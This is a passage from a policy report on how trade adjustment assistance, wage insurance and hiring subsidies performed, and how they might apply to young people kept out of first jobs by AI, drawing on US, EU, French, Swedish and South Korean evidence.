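Multiplying the rates for each stage gives an estimate of how many of every 1,000 people who lost jobs because of trade were reached by the program. Two of the stages have no measured rate. The survey also covered only people who had drawn unemployment benefits, so the calculation needs another step to account for those who never did.

| Gate | Share who get through | Workers left | Basis |
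|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job because of trade | | 1,000 | Starting point |
| Someone petitions for their group | 75% | 750 | Assumption |
| Government certifies the group | 67% | 500 | Measured for petitions, assumed for workers |
| Worker draws unemployment benefits | 80% | 400 | Assumption |
| Worker hears of the program | 90% | 360 | Survey |
| Worker receives a main benefit | 56% | 201 | Survey |

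Of the 201 recipients, about 196 would get income support and 120 would start training within a year.

If every affected group had petitioned and every worker had drawn unemployment benefits, the program would have reached 335 people. If half the groups had petitioned and 70% of the workers had drawn benefits, it would have reached 117. The program therefore probably helped between an eighth and a third of the people it was meant for, and most of the uncertainty comes from steps in the process that nobody has measured.

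The later steps of the calculation imply that 40% of certified workers took part (201 of 500). A rough check gives a rate of about 40% or less, since Dolfin and Berk report 42,000 new participants in fiscal 2008 and the department says it normally certified more than 100,000 workers a year.

Better outreach could have helped, but only to a limited extent. In the example, about 75 of the 199 people who drew unemployment benefits but did not take part would cite a lack of information. Enrolling all of them would raise the number of recipients from 201 to 276. Another 600 of the original 1,000 had dropped out before the survey could count them.

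### Disability benefits and other payments

The program was also tiny compared with the other benefits people drew in places where factories closed. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas that faced more Chinese competition with areas that faced less. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, government payments rose by about $58 per resident. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for about 23 cents of this, compared with about $18 for medical benefits, $10 for Social Security retirement benefits, $8 for disability benefits and $3 for unemployment insurance.

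Disability payments therefore rose by more than 30 times as much as trade assistance. One reason is that they usually last longer, often until retirement, while trade assistance ends after two or three years. Another is that applicants have to show that their health prevents them from working, but not why their job disappeared. Some people with health problems can manage a job they have held for years but cannot find another employer who will hire them, so they apply for disability benefits when the factory closes.

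These benefits reached more people, but they were not designed to compensate for losses from trade. Disability recipients had a strong reason not to return to work, and a healthy 30-year-old who had taken a large pay cut would not qualify.

### The program since 2022

No new group of workers can enter the US program. Its rules narrowed in July 2021, when service workers lost eligibility again, and a termination clause took effect on 1 July 2022. In September 2026, the Department of Labor still had a notice on its website saying that it could neither accept new petitions nor decide pending ones "until further notice".

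By 3 March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering an estimated 192,296 workers were awaiting a decision, according to the Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025). All but 28 had arrived after the program closed to new groups. The pending petitions include ones for 956 workers at Google and 599 at the software company Intuit, but no one has investigated whether trade contributed to those job losses.

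The cut-off also shut out thousands of people whose groups the government had already certified. In Tennessee, about 1,925 Electrolux workers could not get benefits because they still had jobs when it took effect. (The Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* describes the rule more generously, as covering workers who had faced the threat of job loss before that date.)

People who qualified in time keep a lifetime right to training. The 1,200 workers who lost their jobs when a U.S. Steel plant closed in 2016 can still ask for it, so states have to keep the program running even in years when nobody asks. The program's budget fell from $466 million in fiscal 2023 to $29 million in 2024, and the department has requested $28.8 million for 2027. In fiscal 2025 it distributed only $23,300 in wage supplements nationwide.

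Bills to revive the program have made little progress. A March 2026 House bill would repeal the 2015 law's expiry provisions and let a single worker file a petition for a group, but it had not advanced by June, according to congress.wiki's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026). A Senate bill, S. 1449 (U.S. Congress, 2025), includes rules for deciding the petitions that have piled up since July 2021.

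Congress has repeatedly let the trade adjustment program lapse or shrink within a few years of renewing it. A program to compensate people for jobs never created because of AI would face the same risk, although the harm from missing a first job can last ten years.

### The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund

The European Union set up its own fund in 2006. National governments apply to it after large-scale redundancies, and it pays part of the cost of retraining, job-search help and allowances. The usual minimum was 1,000 redundancies at first, then 500, and has been 200 since 2021. Workers don't apply themselves, so they get help only if their government thinks an application is worth the trouble. Governments have used only a small part of the money available.

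In 2013 the European Court of Auditors found that nearly all of the eligible workers in the cases it examined could get help suited to their needs. But about a third of the money went to income support that national governments would have paid anyway. Approval took an average of 41 weeks, and many people need to find work sooner than that.

For 2014–20, the EU added a rule that came close to covering people who had never been hired. In regions with high youth unemployment, a government could extend the aid to young people who were not in work, education or training, even if they had never worked for the firm that was closing. They had to be under 25, or under 30 if the government chose, and they could not outnumber the redundant workers receiving help.

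Greece, Ireland and Belgium used the rule to include young people, but most applications covered only redundant workers. In one Irish case, 108 people had lost their jobs at PWA International, an aircraft repair company, and the plan also allowed help for up to 108 young people.

The rule avoided the claimant problem because young people did not have to show that they would have got a job at the firm. The government used the number of redundancies as a rough measure of the damage to the local labour market, and then chose young people who needed help. But if a large employer stops recruiting graduates and dismisses nobody, there are no redundancies to count, so the rule does not allow the fund to help any young people.

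### What the gates would do to someone never hired

The calculation for the US program began with 1,000 people who had lost jobs, so it left out everyone who would have worked in a factory that was never built. Based on estimates of the effect of Chinese competition, lower job creation could account for between a sixth and a half of the decline in manufacturing jobs after the 2000 trade vote. If each destroyed job put one person out of work, there would be between 200 and 1,000 jobs never created for every 1,000 destroyed. The 201 recipients would then represent between 10% and 17% of all the missing jobs, counting both those destroyed and those never created.

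No one could have qualified for assistance by missing out on one of those forgone jobs. The table applies the US program's 2015 rules to a graduate who might have filled one of the five planned posts that the 100-person firm cancelled because of AI. It assumes that Congress replaced "trade" with "AI" in the law and changed nothing else.

| Gate | What the program requires | What happens to the graduate |
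|---|---|---|
| Petition | A group that has lost jobs or hours, or faces that threat | The firm's staff still have their jobs, and the applicants do not know one another |
| Cause | Evidence that AI contributed importantly to the losses | There are no losses to investigate |
| Notice | A list of names from the employer | The firm never advertised, so it has no list |
| Work history | 26 weeks with the firm in the past year | None |
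| Deadline | Enrolment within 26 weeks of job loss or certification | There is no job loss to count from |
| Training | An approved course, or a waiver | Possible, if the graduate could get this far |
| Payment | A weekly sum equal to the last unemployment benefit | Usually nothing, because the graduate has never received one |

Congress could remove some of these obstacles by changing a few words, for example to let a state petition on behalf of an occupation and to start the clock at certification. Replacing the evidence of cause would be harder. An investigator who suspects import competition can use customs records to compare imports of a product with the firm's sales. No such records exist for AI, and a firm that cancels posts may have rising sales, which would count against a petition based on imports.

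The payment rule would have to be replaced with either a flat amount or an amount based on typical starting pay in the occupation.

Training seems the easiest benefit to extend to new entrants because it does not depend on a previous wage, but the law requires a reasonable expectation of a job at the end of any approved course. A graduate with an accounting degree who cannot find work because firms have stopped hiring junior accountants would not qualify for more training in accounting. She would have to train for a different occupation, and the program would help her only if employers in that field were still hiring beginners.

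## What trade adjustment programs did for participants

Two careful evaluations of the US trade adjustment program reached opposite conclusions. One found that participants earned about $37,000 less over four years than similar people outside the program. The other found that workers covered by the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years than they would have otherwise. Which finding is closer to the truth matters for plans to help people whom AI has kept out of work, because most proposals include some kind of retraining.

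### Comparing participants with other unemployed workers

The Department of Labor's national evaluation followed people who lost manufacturing jobs in 2005 and 2006. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with unemployed manufacturing workers whom the program did not cover, the same kind of comparison group that Berk and Schochet used for non-participants. The evaluators used each person's age, education, past earnings, time in the old job and other details to estimate how likely that person was to participate. They then gave the most weight to comparison workers whose estimated likelihood was close to a participant's.

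The program greatly increased training. Over four years, 66% of participants took a course, versus 27% of the comparison group, and participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, versus six. About half earned a certificate or degree, versus a fifth, but participants' earnings did not catch up with the comparison group's.

| Year after job loss | Participants' earnings | Comparison group's earnings | Difference |
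|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,053 | $15,728 | −$12,674 |
| 2 | $9,574 | $22,561 | −$12,987 |
| 3 | $13,548 | $20,999 | −$7,451 |
| 4 | $15,917 | $19,189 | −$3,273 |

The evaluators expected a large earnings gap in the first two years, when many participants were studying instead of working. They expected participants to pull ahead afterwards, but that did not happen. By the fourth year participants worked almost as many weeks as the comparison group (33 against 35), so most of the remaining gap came from lower weekly pay. About a third of the narrowing since the second year came from a fall in the comparison group's earnings.

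Younger participants did better than older ones. Among those under 30 when they lost their jobs, 87% received training, and from the middle of the third year the group's earnings were statistically indistinguishable from those of its comparison group. Participants aged 60 or over still earned about $1,350 a quarter less than their comparison group at the end of the fourth year. Among those aged 50 or over, 19% had retired, compared with 14% of their comparison group.

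People who trained also ended up closer to their comparison group, with a gap of $569 in the last quarter, compared with $1,274 for people who only drew income support. These figures are weaker evidence, because participants and their counsellors chose who would train. Among people who had trained for an occupation and had a job in the fourth year, only 37% worked in that occupation.

Dolfin and Schochet (2012), in *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, used these results to calculate a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. Participants bore $26,837 of it, mostly through lower earnings, and everyone else bore $26,965. Participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement to be better off over their whole careers.

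That total leaves out a possible political benefit. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists three aims for the program: easing workers' transition, compensating them for injury and reducing pressure for tariffs. Dolfin and Schochet calculate that the program's benefits would exceed its costs if it helped Congress pass free-trade laws even slightly, but they cannot show that it did. Supporters of compensation for AI could make a similar argument about public acceptance of the technology, and it would be just as hard to test.

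### How much the comparison group matters

Participants may have enrolled because they were struggling to find work. If so, they would have earned less than the comparison group even without the program, and the evaluation would make the program look worse than it was.

The evaluators therefore tried a second comparison, limited to people who had used up their unemployment benefits. In this comparison, the fourth-year earnings gap shrank to $146, participants worked about three weeks more, and the net cost to society fell to $27,494.

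Comparing only people who used up their unemployment benefits probably makes the program look more effective than it was. More than 80% of participants used up their benefits, but only 45% of the original comparison group did. Many participants kept drawing benefits because they were in training, whereas other people usually run out because they cannot find a job. The restricted comparison therefore compares participants with people who had unusually poor prospects. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) treats the results of the original and restricted comparisons as the lower and upper ends of a range.

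Non-participants earned about as much as their own comparison group, which is reassuring, because if the weaker half of eligible workers had enrolled, the stronger half should have earned more than that group. But the margin of error was about plus or minus $600 a quarter, almost as large as the $761 by which participants were behind in the final quarter. The check can rule out a large bias, but a bias within that margin could still account for most of the fourth-year gap.

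### Lenient and strict investigators

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compares workers in a way that does not depend on who chose to enrol. It uses differences in how often Department of Labor investigators approve petitions. Officials told Hyman that they assign cases mainly by workload, though they also consider an investigator's experience with a company or industry.

Suppose two similar furniture plants close in the same month. One plant's petition goes to an investigator who approves 70% of cases, and the other's goes to one who approves 60%. Workers at the first plant are more likely to get help, for a reason unrelated to their skills or prospects. Across thousands of petitions, differences in later earnings between workers whose petitions went to more and less lenient investigators can be traced to the program.

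The calculation has the same form as the one for GitHub's contract reviews:

1. For each petition, find the share of the investigator's other cases that ended in approval.
2. Estimate how much a more lenient investigator raises the chance of approval. Ten percentage points more leniency raised it by about six points.
3. Estimate how much a more lenient investigator raises workers' later earnings, comparing workers in the same industry and allowing for the investigator's experience.
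4. Divide the change in earnings by the change in the chance of approval.

Approval raised workers' earnings by an estimated $10,256 a year in the second to tenth years after the decision. Workers whose investigator was ten points more lenient were six points more likely to be approved and earned about $615 a year more, and $615 ÷ 0.06 is about $10,250. In the same data, approved workers earned $964 a year less than denied workers. But workers whose industries face the most foreign competition are the most likely to win approval, and they probably also have the worst prospects.

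Hyman linked petitions to Census Bureau records of about 300,000 workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia. Workers gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than they would have without the program. This total is lower than the yearly average suggests because it includes the training period and because Hyman estimates it separately, counting years missing from the records as years without earnings. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from working more. The abstract of the 2022 version gives the same main results.

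The gain was largest soon after training, then shrank each year and had vanished by the tenth. Hyman suggests that the courses taught skills that employers wanted for only a few years. Most of the courses were vocational and shorter than a college degree. The gain did not fade in states where people trained for longer, which supports this explanation. Those states may differ in other ways, however. In areas with high unemployment, approval made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

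The estimated gain is large enough to call for caution. It is an average over everyone in the approved groups, including those who never enrolled. If 40% took part, as the calculation of the program's reach implies, and only they benefited, each would have gained about $125,000 over ten years. That would be an extraordinary return on a year or two of vocational training for workers who earned about $27,000 a year before their layoffs. Take-up may have been higher in Hyman's sample, or the true gain may be smaller than his estimate.

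### Why the evaluations disagree

| | National evaluation | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Job losses in 2005–06 | Records from 1990 to 2011 |
| Comparison group | Similar unemployed workers outside the program | Similar workers whose petition went to a stricter investigator |
| Whose effect | People who took part | Workers whose approval depended on the investigator, enrolled or not |
| Follow-up | Up to four years after job loss | Ten years after the decision |
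| Result | About $37,000 less over four years | About $50,000 more over ten years |

The length of follow-up is the most common explanation for the conflicting results, but it cannot fully explain them. The average trainee spent about a year and a half in training, so a four-year study observes only about two and a half years afterwards. To make up the $37,000 by the end of the tenth year, however, participants in the national evaluation would have had to earn about $6,200 a year more than the comparison group in each of years five to ten, and in the fourth year they were still earning $3,300 less. In Hyman's results, the gain appears as soon as training ends and is largest in the early years, so the two evaluations conflict over the third and fourth years, which both cover.

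The recession that began in December 2007 probably explains part of this. About half of the trainees in the national evaluation finished their courses after it began, while most of the comparison group had gone back to work earlier. The workers in Hyman's study finished training in good economic years as well as bad ones.

The two studies also used different comparison groups. Everyone in Hyman's study worked at a plant where someone had petitioned for trade assistance, and chance partly determined who received it. The national evaluation compared workers who had lost their jobs to trade with workers who mostly had not. Schochet and colleagues could match the two groups on work history, but not on everything that affects how easily someone finds another job. Hyman's simple comparison of approved and denied workers shows that such differences can hide a gain from assistance.

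The evaluations also measure the program's effect on different people. Hyman's estimate describes workers with a debatable link to trade, whose petitions some investigators would approve and others would deny. The national evaluation describes participants from every approved group, including those in industries that imports had devastated. Hyman left out anyone who had earned more than $50,000 in any year before the petition, and his sample best represents stand-alone manufacturing plants in rural areas. He found no significant difference between industries that trade affected more and less, which suggests that who was studied matters less than the choice of comparison group.

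Hyman's method better controls for hidden differences between workers, so the program probably helped participants more than the national evaluation suggests. But his results come from a narrower group and are surprisingly large. The national evaluation is still the better evidence on who gained least, and it found that older participants and those who did not train did.

### Critics and defenders

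The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, used the national evaluation to argue against the program. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2013), its analyst David Muhlhausen calls the program ineffective and costly, and says it gives overly generous benefits to a small fraction of laid-off workers. He is right that the average participant had not gained after four years, even measured against the more favourable comparison group. But the evaluators warned that four years might be too short to judge the program, especially during a deep recession.

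The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, calls the national evaluation flawed for this reason and prefers Hyman's. It says the $50,000 gain far exceeds the cost of the program's services. Hyman is more cautious, estimating a return to society of between 0% and 9.1% a year, depending on how much the taxes that fund the program damage the economy. He regards this range as a lower bound because many workers in the approved groups never enrolled. He also finds that the extra tax on workers' higher earnings does not cover the program's costs.

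### Paying people to take a lower-paid job

Wage insurance, by contrast, pays people for returning to work. If a worker aged 50 or over was laid off from a $40,000 job and took one paying $30,000, the trade program's wage supplement would pay half the difference, $5,000 a year, for up to two years. The supplement was available only if the new job paid no more than $50,000 (Stettner 2021).

Schochet and colleagues found that 79% of people who received the supplement were working in the first three months after job loss, compared with 55% of similar workers. Nearly three years later, the figures were 82% and 55%. But under the rules at the time, people could get the supplement only if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks, so the study compared people who had found work quickly with people who might not have. The evaluators themselves had serious doubts about this comparison.

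Hyman and two other economists, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, avoided this problem when they studied the permanent version of wage insurance, which began in 2009. They compared workers who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with workers who were just under 50. The two groups should be almost identical, except that the older workers were eligible for wage insurance. The comparison includes everyone in both groups, so it doesn't matter that only some of the older workers claimed the money.

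Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the first years after the layoff and earned more in total, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The economists concluded that the program paid for itself.

To see how that is possible, suppose two years of the supplement cost $10,000. If a worker returns to work 22 weeks earlier because of it, the government saves $7,700 in unemployment benefits at $350 a week. She also earns about $12,700 more, which brings in about $3,200 at a tax rate of 25%. The government gains about $10,900 in total, slightly more than the supplement cost. But if half of the recipients would have returned just as quickly without the money, the average gain falls to about $5,450 and the program loses money. The comparison at age 50 already accounts for such people because it includes them. It does not show whether eligible workers took jobs that slightly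 younger applicants would otherwise have got.

### What applies to people who were never hired

Both evaluations suggest that training costs people a lot of income before it can help them. In the national evaluation, participants fell more than $25,000 behind in the first two years, and income support did not make up the difference. A graduate who can find only casual work should lose less pay by training than an experienced factory worker would, and she has longer to benefit from the training. But she may have no savings or unemployment benefits, so she would still need an income while she trained.

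Starting training sooner also seems to help. D'Amico and Schochet report that people who entered training sooner had better results later, though this doesn't prove cause, since more motivated people may enrol sooner. They found no clear difference by course length, which conflicts with Hyman's finding that the gains lasted only in states with longer training. A program for entrants could start people quickly and still offer long courses.

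An evaluation of such a program would need to last about ten years, because a bad start to a career can reduce earnings for that long and the gain Hyman found had disappeared by then. It would also need a fair comparison group from the beginning. A fixed eligibility cutoff, such as the age limit for wage insurance, provides one without denying help at random.

Other results may not transfer to people whose jobs were never created. The workers in these studies had held jobs, often for years. Many in Hyman's study gained by moving to industries or places that were still hiring, which would be harder if AI reduced entry-level hiring in many industries at once. Even the youngest group in the national evaluation, which recovered best, had already worked, and by the fourth year it included only 99 participants.

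The Century Foundation has also proposed extending the trade program to people who lose their jobs to technology, with the Department of Labor keeping a list of affected occupations. The list would make it much easier to prove what caused each layoff, but the plan covers only permanently displaced workers.

Wage insurance has the most encouraging results, but its formula uses the worker's previous wage, and new entrants don't have one. If the government used typical starting pay instead, an accounting graduate who took a $35,000 job when junior accountants usually start at $50,000 would receive half the difference, or $7,500 a year. A graduate who preferred the lower-paid job and had never applied to an accounting firm would receive the same amount. Unlike a displaced worker's last wage, a typical starting wage is not evidence of what a particular person lost, only of what someone in that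 occupation might have earned.

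## Paying employers to hire new entrants

A hiring subsidy is a payment or tax credit for an employer who takes on a certain kind of worker. It makes beginners cheaper to hire, which can lead some employers to fill posts they would otherwise have left empty or never planned. Because employers choose whom to hire, a subsidy avoids the problem of identifying claimants. But employers also collect the money for people they would have hired anyway.

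### What an additional job costs

Economists call that wasted money deadweight. Some of the remaining money also achieves less than it seems to because of displacement, which happens when a subsidised recruit takes the place of another worker or of someone a rival firm would have hired.

Suppose a government subsidises 100 hires, of which employers would have made 75 without the money. Of the other 25, five merely displace someone else. That leaves 20 additional jobs, meaning jobs that exist only because of the policy. In general,

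additional share = (1 − deadweight share) × (1 − displacement share)

cost per additional job = subsidy per hire ÷ additional share

In this example the additional share is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so each additional job costs five times the subsidy.

South Korea's Youth Job Recovery Plan of August 2026 subsidises both young recruits and their employers (양, 2026, *청년 취업 땐 지원금 최대 1800만원…지방 중기 月100만원 효과*). A young person who joins a small or medium-sized firm in the most favoured regions will receive up to 18 million won (about $13,000) over two years, compared with up to 7.2 million now. The employer can separately receive up to 7.2 million won over one year if it keeps the recruit for at least six months. The government can therefore spend up to 25.2 million won on one hire.

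| Additional share | Cost per additional job, worker's payment only | Cost per additional job, both payments |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 million won | 50.4 million won |
| 25% | 72 million won | 100.8 million won |
| 16% | 112.5 million won | 157.5 million won |

According to *청년 일자리에 43조 투입...공공 절반은 한시직·민간은 보조금 유인* (김, 2026), workers in their twenties at small firms earn 2.3 million won a month on average. That is 55.2 million won over two years. If fewer than about 46% of the hires are additional, the government spends more on each additional job than it would by paying a young person's entire wages for two years.

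These are gross costs. The net cost to the government is lower because a person who finds work pays taxes and may stop drawing benefits. An additional job that lasts four years also costs half as much per year of work as one that ends when the payments do.

### Choosing which hires to pay for

The share of subsidized hires that would not have happened otherwise depends partly on which hires the government pays for. Suppose three firms each start the year with 20 young workers and lose eight. Without a subsidy, a growing firm would hire 12 people, a steady firm eight and a shrinking firm four. A $5,000 payment would persuade each firm to hire one more person, but only if the firm is paid for that extra person.

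The table compares paying for every hire, paying only for headcount above a set level, and cutting payroll tax by $5,000 for every young worker. It does not account for displacement.

| What the government pays for | Workers paid for | Additional jobs | Total cost | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every young hire | 27 | 3 | $135,000 | $45,000 |
| Young headcount above last year's 20 | 6 | 2 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
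| Young headcount above 16 | 15 | 3 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Every young worker, through a tax cut | 63 | 3 | $315,000 | $105,000 |

Paying only for growth is the cheapest way to create a job, but it gives the shrinking firm no reason to hire, because that firm would have to hire nine people, five more than it would have hired anyway, before receiving anything. A lower threshold would give it a reason, but the program would then pay the other two firms for more hires they would have made anyway.

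This matters for AI because the employers that have cut junior hiring most probably have falling junior headcount. If the threshold is last year's headcount, a firm in the middle of such a cut gets nothing for slowing it down. After the cut, the firm's threshold is low, so it can collect money for reversing part of the cut.

### Paying for every hire in France

France tried the simplest design during the financial crisis. From December 2008 to the end of 2009, it reduced the social contributions that firms with fewer than ten employees paid on new recruits earning up to 1.6 times the minimum wage.

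The government kept the scheme secret until the day it took effect, so firms could not change their size or postpone hiring in order to benefit. IZA's *Hiring credits stimulated employment during recession in France* describes how this let researchers compare firms with six to nine employees, which qualified, with similar firms with 10 to 14, which did not, before and after the announcement. French law imposed no other change in labour costs at ten employees that could explain a difference between them.

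Hiring at the smaller firms rose significantly within three months. *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2019) reports significant gains in employment and no effect on wages, so employers had not simply used the money to raise pay for people they were hiring anyway. Nor did they lay off existing staff to replace them with subsidised recruits, a form of gaming known as churning.

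Even so, the economists estimate that about 84% of the subsidised hires would have happened without the credit. Although only about 16% were additional, the gross cost per job created was only about a quarter of a year's labour cost, because the payments were small. If each additional hire counts as one job, the payments averaged about 4% of a year's labour cost per subsidised hire (0.25 × 0.16). About 90% of hires in France were for temporary jobs, so many of the payments would not have lasted long.

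In an article for VoxEU, the economists subtract the social benefits that the new recruits no longer needed and arrive at a net cost per job of about zero.

A subsidy can therefore be worthwhile even if most of it goes to employers who did not need it. But the result does not apply directly to South Korea, where the maximum payment is nearly half of two years' pay at a small firm. If 16% of the subsidized jobs there were additional, each additional job would be very expensive. A larger subsidy should persuade more employers to create jobs, but it would have to persuade many more to be worthwhile.

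### A short credit that nobody expected

Much of the French success came from the circumstances, which Bocconi University's *When tax credits help employment recovery* lists: the credit was one-off, temporary and unexpected, it covered a small group of firms, the minimum wage kept many wages up, and unemployment was high.

Each of these would be hard to reproduce in a response to AI. Surprise matters because employers who know a subsidy is coming have a reason to wait. A firm that planned to recruit in October may postpone until January to collect the money. It then receives a subsidy for a hire it had already planned, and a graduate spends three more months without a job.

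An expiry date gives firms the opposite incentive, to bring forward hires they would have made the following year. That can be useful in a recession, when the aim is to get people into work before demand recovers. The French researchers found no slowdown in small firms' growth after the credit ended, so the policy did more than change the timing of hires. But if AI permanently reduces the need for beginners, there may be no later hires to bring forward.

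The effect of a hiring subsidy also depends on whether wages can adjust. When the minimum wage holds pay above what an employer thinks a beginner is worth, a subsidy can make the hire worthwhile. If pay can move freely, a permanent subsidy lets workers bargain for higher wages, so less of the money goes towards extra jobs. Cahuc and his co-authors used a model of the labour market to test other versions of the policy, and found that permanent credits with flexible wages would have cost much more per job.

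The effect was also stronger where employers found it easier to recruit. This suggests a subsidy would work better for office jobs that attract hundreds of applicants than for employers who already have vacancies they cannot fill.

### Paying only for growth

*Do Hiring Credits Work in Recessions* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2014), an earlier version of the French research, calculates that paying only for employment above 99% of a firm's previous level would have created about four times as many jobs for the same money, assuming that as many firms claimed the credit. The best threshold was slightly below a firm's previous employment because many firms were shrinking, and a threshold they couldn't reach would have given them no incentive to hire.

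The United States had already tried a threshold in the New Jobs Tax Credit of 1977 and 1978. A firm added up the first $4,200 of each worker's annual pay, and the credit was half the amount by which this total exceeded 102% of the previous year's total. A firm could therefore claim at most $2,100 for each extra worker, and its total credit was capped at $100,000 a year.

Employers could exploit the formula because it counted only the first $4,200 of each person's pay, so two people who each worked half the year could count for twice as much as one person who worked all of it. Congress added a further limit based on the growth of a firm's total payroll, which reduced the room for abuse but made the credit more difficult to understand.

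In 1979 the economists Jeffrey Perloff and Michael Wachter used a government survey to show that firms that knew about the credit had grown more than three percentage points faster than firms that did not. This is weak evidence that the credit caused the growth, because firms that were already expanding had more reason to find out about a credit for expansion. The same problem arises with the companies that bought Copilot, which were growing faster before the product existed. The economist John Bishop studied construction, retail and other distribution, where employment rose by more than a million in a year, and attributed between 150,000 and 670,000 of those jobs to the credit.

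American states have since offered many credits with different rules, and David Neumark and Diego Grijalva compared their results in a 2017 paper. Most kinds had no clear effect on employment growth. Those that did better included credits for hiring unemployed people, credits paid in cash to firms that owed no tax, and credits the state could take back if a firm missed its job targets. The gains came mainly around the Great Recession. Some credits raised hiring much more than employment, which suggests churning.

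A rule based on headcount would prevent this, because it would pay nothing to a firm that dismissed ten beginners and recruited ten others.

Employers can game headcount rules in other ways. An owner may move new staff to a newly registered company with no history, or split one full-time job into two part-time ones. A firm whose credit depends only on its number of young workers could replace a 40-year-old with a 24-year-old. Governments can limit this by counting hours across all companies with the same owner and requiring total employment to rise as well, but each added rule makes the credit less attractive to small employers with no tax department.

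South Korea announced a subsidy tied to hiring targets in June 2026, two months before its youth jobs plan. *'지역 청년' 뽑으면 보조금 혜택....정부 재정 지원과 채용 연계한다* (최, 2026) reports that companies receiving large investment subsidies will get more if they exceed their hiring plans and will have to repay money if they fall short. A company could submit a modest plan that is easy to beat, but the government partly guards against this by giving applicants with higher targets a better chance of being selected. The repayment rule resembles those in the state credits that Neumark and Grijalva found more effective.

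### Cutting payroll tax for an age group

A government can also make all young workers cheaper to employ, instead of paying for hires. Sweden did this in 2007 and went further in 2009, when it cut the payroll tax on workers aged 26 and under from about 31% of pay to about 15%. It withdrew the cut in stages in 2015 and 2016.

Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim (2019) used government records to compare workers covered by the cut with slightly older workers, before and after it began. They found that the share of young people in work rose by two to three percentage points. Young workers' take-home pay did not rise relative to that of older colleagues, so employers kept most of the saving. Firms with many young employees received the most money, and expanded their workforce, investment and sales. They also raised pay for staff of all ages, so part of the money went to people the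 policy was not meant to help.

This kind of comparison can exaggerate the effect. If employers hired a 25-year-old instead of a 28-year-old because the younger one was cheaper, the covered group would gain a job and the comparison group would lose one, so the gap between them would grow by two jobs even though none had been added. The growth of youth-heavy firms suggests that employers did more than replace older workers with younger ones, though some of that growth could have come at the expense of competitors.

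Employers have little opportunity to game a tax cut for an age group, since they gain nothing by replacing one young worker with another. But the cut is expensive, because it also goes to every young person who would have had a job anyway. Suppose 60 of every 100 young people would work without the cut and 62.5 work with it. The government cuts tax for 62.5 workers to gain 2.5 jobs, or 25 workers for each additional job. If the cut is worth 16% of pay, each additional year of work costs 25 × 0.16 = 4 years' pay.

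Actual estimates are similar. Johan Egebark and Niklas Kaunitz studied the first years of the reform and calculated that each job cost more than four times as much as hiring someone directly at the average wage.

Later results are more favorable to the policy. In a 2021 paper, Saez, Schoefer and Seim followed the same workers for longer and found that the effect on employment doubled in the later years of the reform. In the invented example, that would reduce the cost to about two years' pay. They also found that people remained more likely to work after they became too old for the lower rate, and that youth employment stayed high for at least three years after the government withdrew it.

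This is the most hopeful finding for people who miss out on a first job. If a subsidised job leads to lasting work, a payment lasting only a year or two may prevent some of the scarring that follows a bad start. The effect may have persisted partly because employers got used to recruiting young people and partly because the workers gained experience.

### Credits for people who struggle to find work

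A government can reduce deadweight by subsidising only hires that employers would probably not have made otherwise. The US Work Opportunity Tax Credit, which Congress introduced in 1996, covers groups such as welfare recipients, people with criminal convictions and some veterans. For most groups it is worth 40% of the first $6,000 of wages, up to $2,400, if the person works at least 400 hours.

The economist Sarah Hamersma studied welfare and food-stamp recipients in Wisconsin and found that eligibility for the credit brought small gains in employment, which soon disappeared. Many employers never claimed the credit for people who qualified. The GAO concluded in 2001 that employers did not appear to be dismissing people as soon as they had worked the 400 hours needed for the full credit, which the rule might have tempted employers to do.

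Singling people out for a subsidy can also harm them. In an experiment in Dayton, Ohio, in the early 1980s, officials gave randomly chosen job-seekers on welfare a voucher to show employers, who could exchange it for a subsidy. Gary Burtless reported that about 13% of those with vouchers found work, compared with 21% of those without. Employers seem to have taken the voucher as a sign that something was wrong with the applicant.

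A credit for graduates who had been out of work for a year might carry a similar stigma, so an age limit is safer, although it also covers many people who need no help. Restricting the credit to people harmed by AI would not solve this problem, because nobody can tell which applicants AI has harmed.

### South Korea's plan

The Korean government justifies its plan partly with the statistic that young people in South Korea lost 211,000 jobs between July 2022 and July 2025, 98.6% of them in industries highly exposed to AI. The Korea Times' *'I feel sorry toward my parents'* (2026) attributes the statistic to the Bank of Korea, the central bank, though the finance ministry also cites it.

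The figure compares two dates and doesn't estimate what would have happened without AI, so it shows where jobs disappeared but not why. Exposed industries lost about 208,000 jobs and all the others together lost about 3,000, but the second number is net of gains. If hospitals had hired 40,000 fewer young people, the total loss would have been 251,000, and the exposed industries' share would have fallen to 83% even though their own job losses were the same.

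The starting date also matters, because July 2022 was four months before the release of ChatGPT and close to the end of the pandemic technology boom. A fall in the number of young people would also reduce youth employment, but it would not explain why almost all the loss was in exposed industries. AI is a plausible explanation for that concentration, but so are falling demand for software after the boom and a preference for experienced staff in those industries.

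The central bank is more careful than the politicians about blaming AI. The 세계일보 editorial *AI발 청년 고용난 악화일로, 근본 해법 시급하다* (2026) reports the bank's newer count of 285,000 youth jobs lost in four years, 94% of them in industries highly exposed to AI, such as programming, information services and publishing. The bank says it is hard to name AI as the main cause, and that AI has sped up or amplified changes in how firms recruit and work. If the bank counted both periods the same way, the loss outside highly exposed industries has grown from about 3,000 to 17,000, so job losses may be spreading beyond them.

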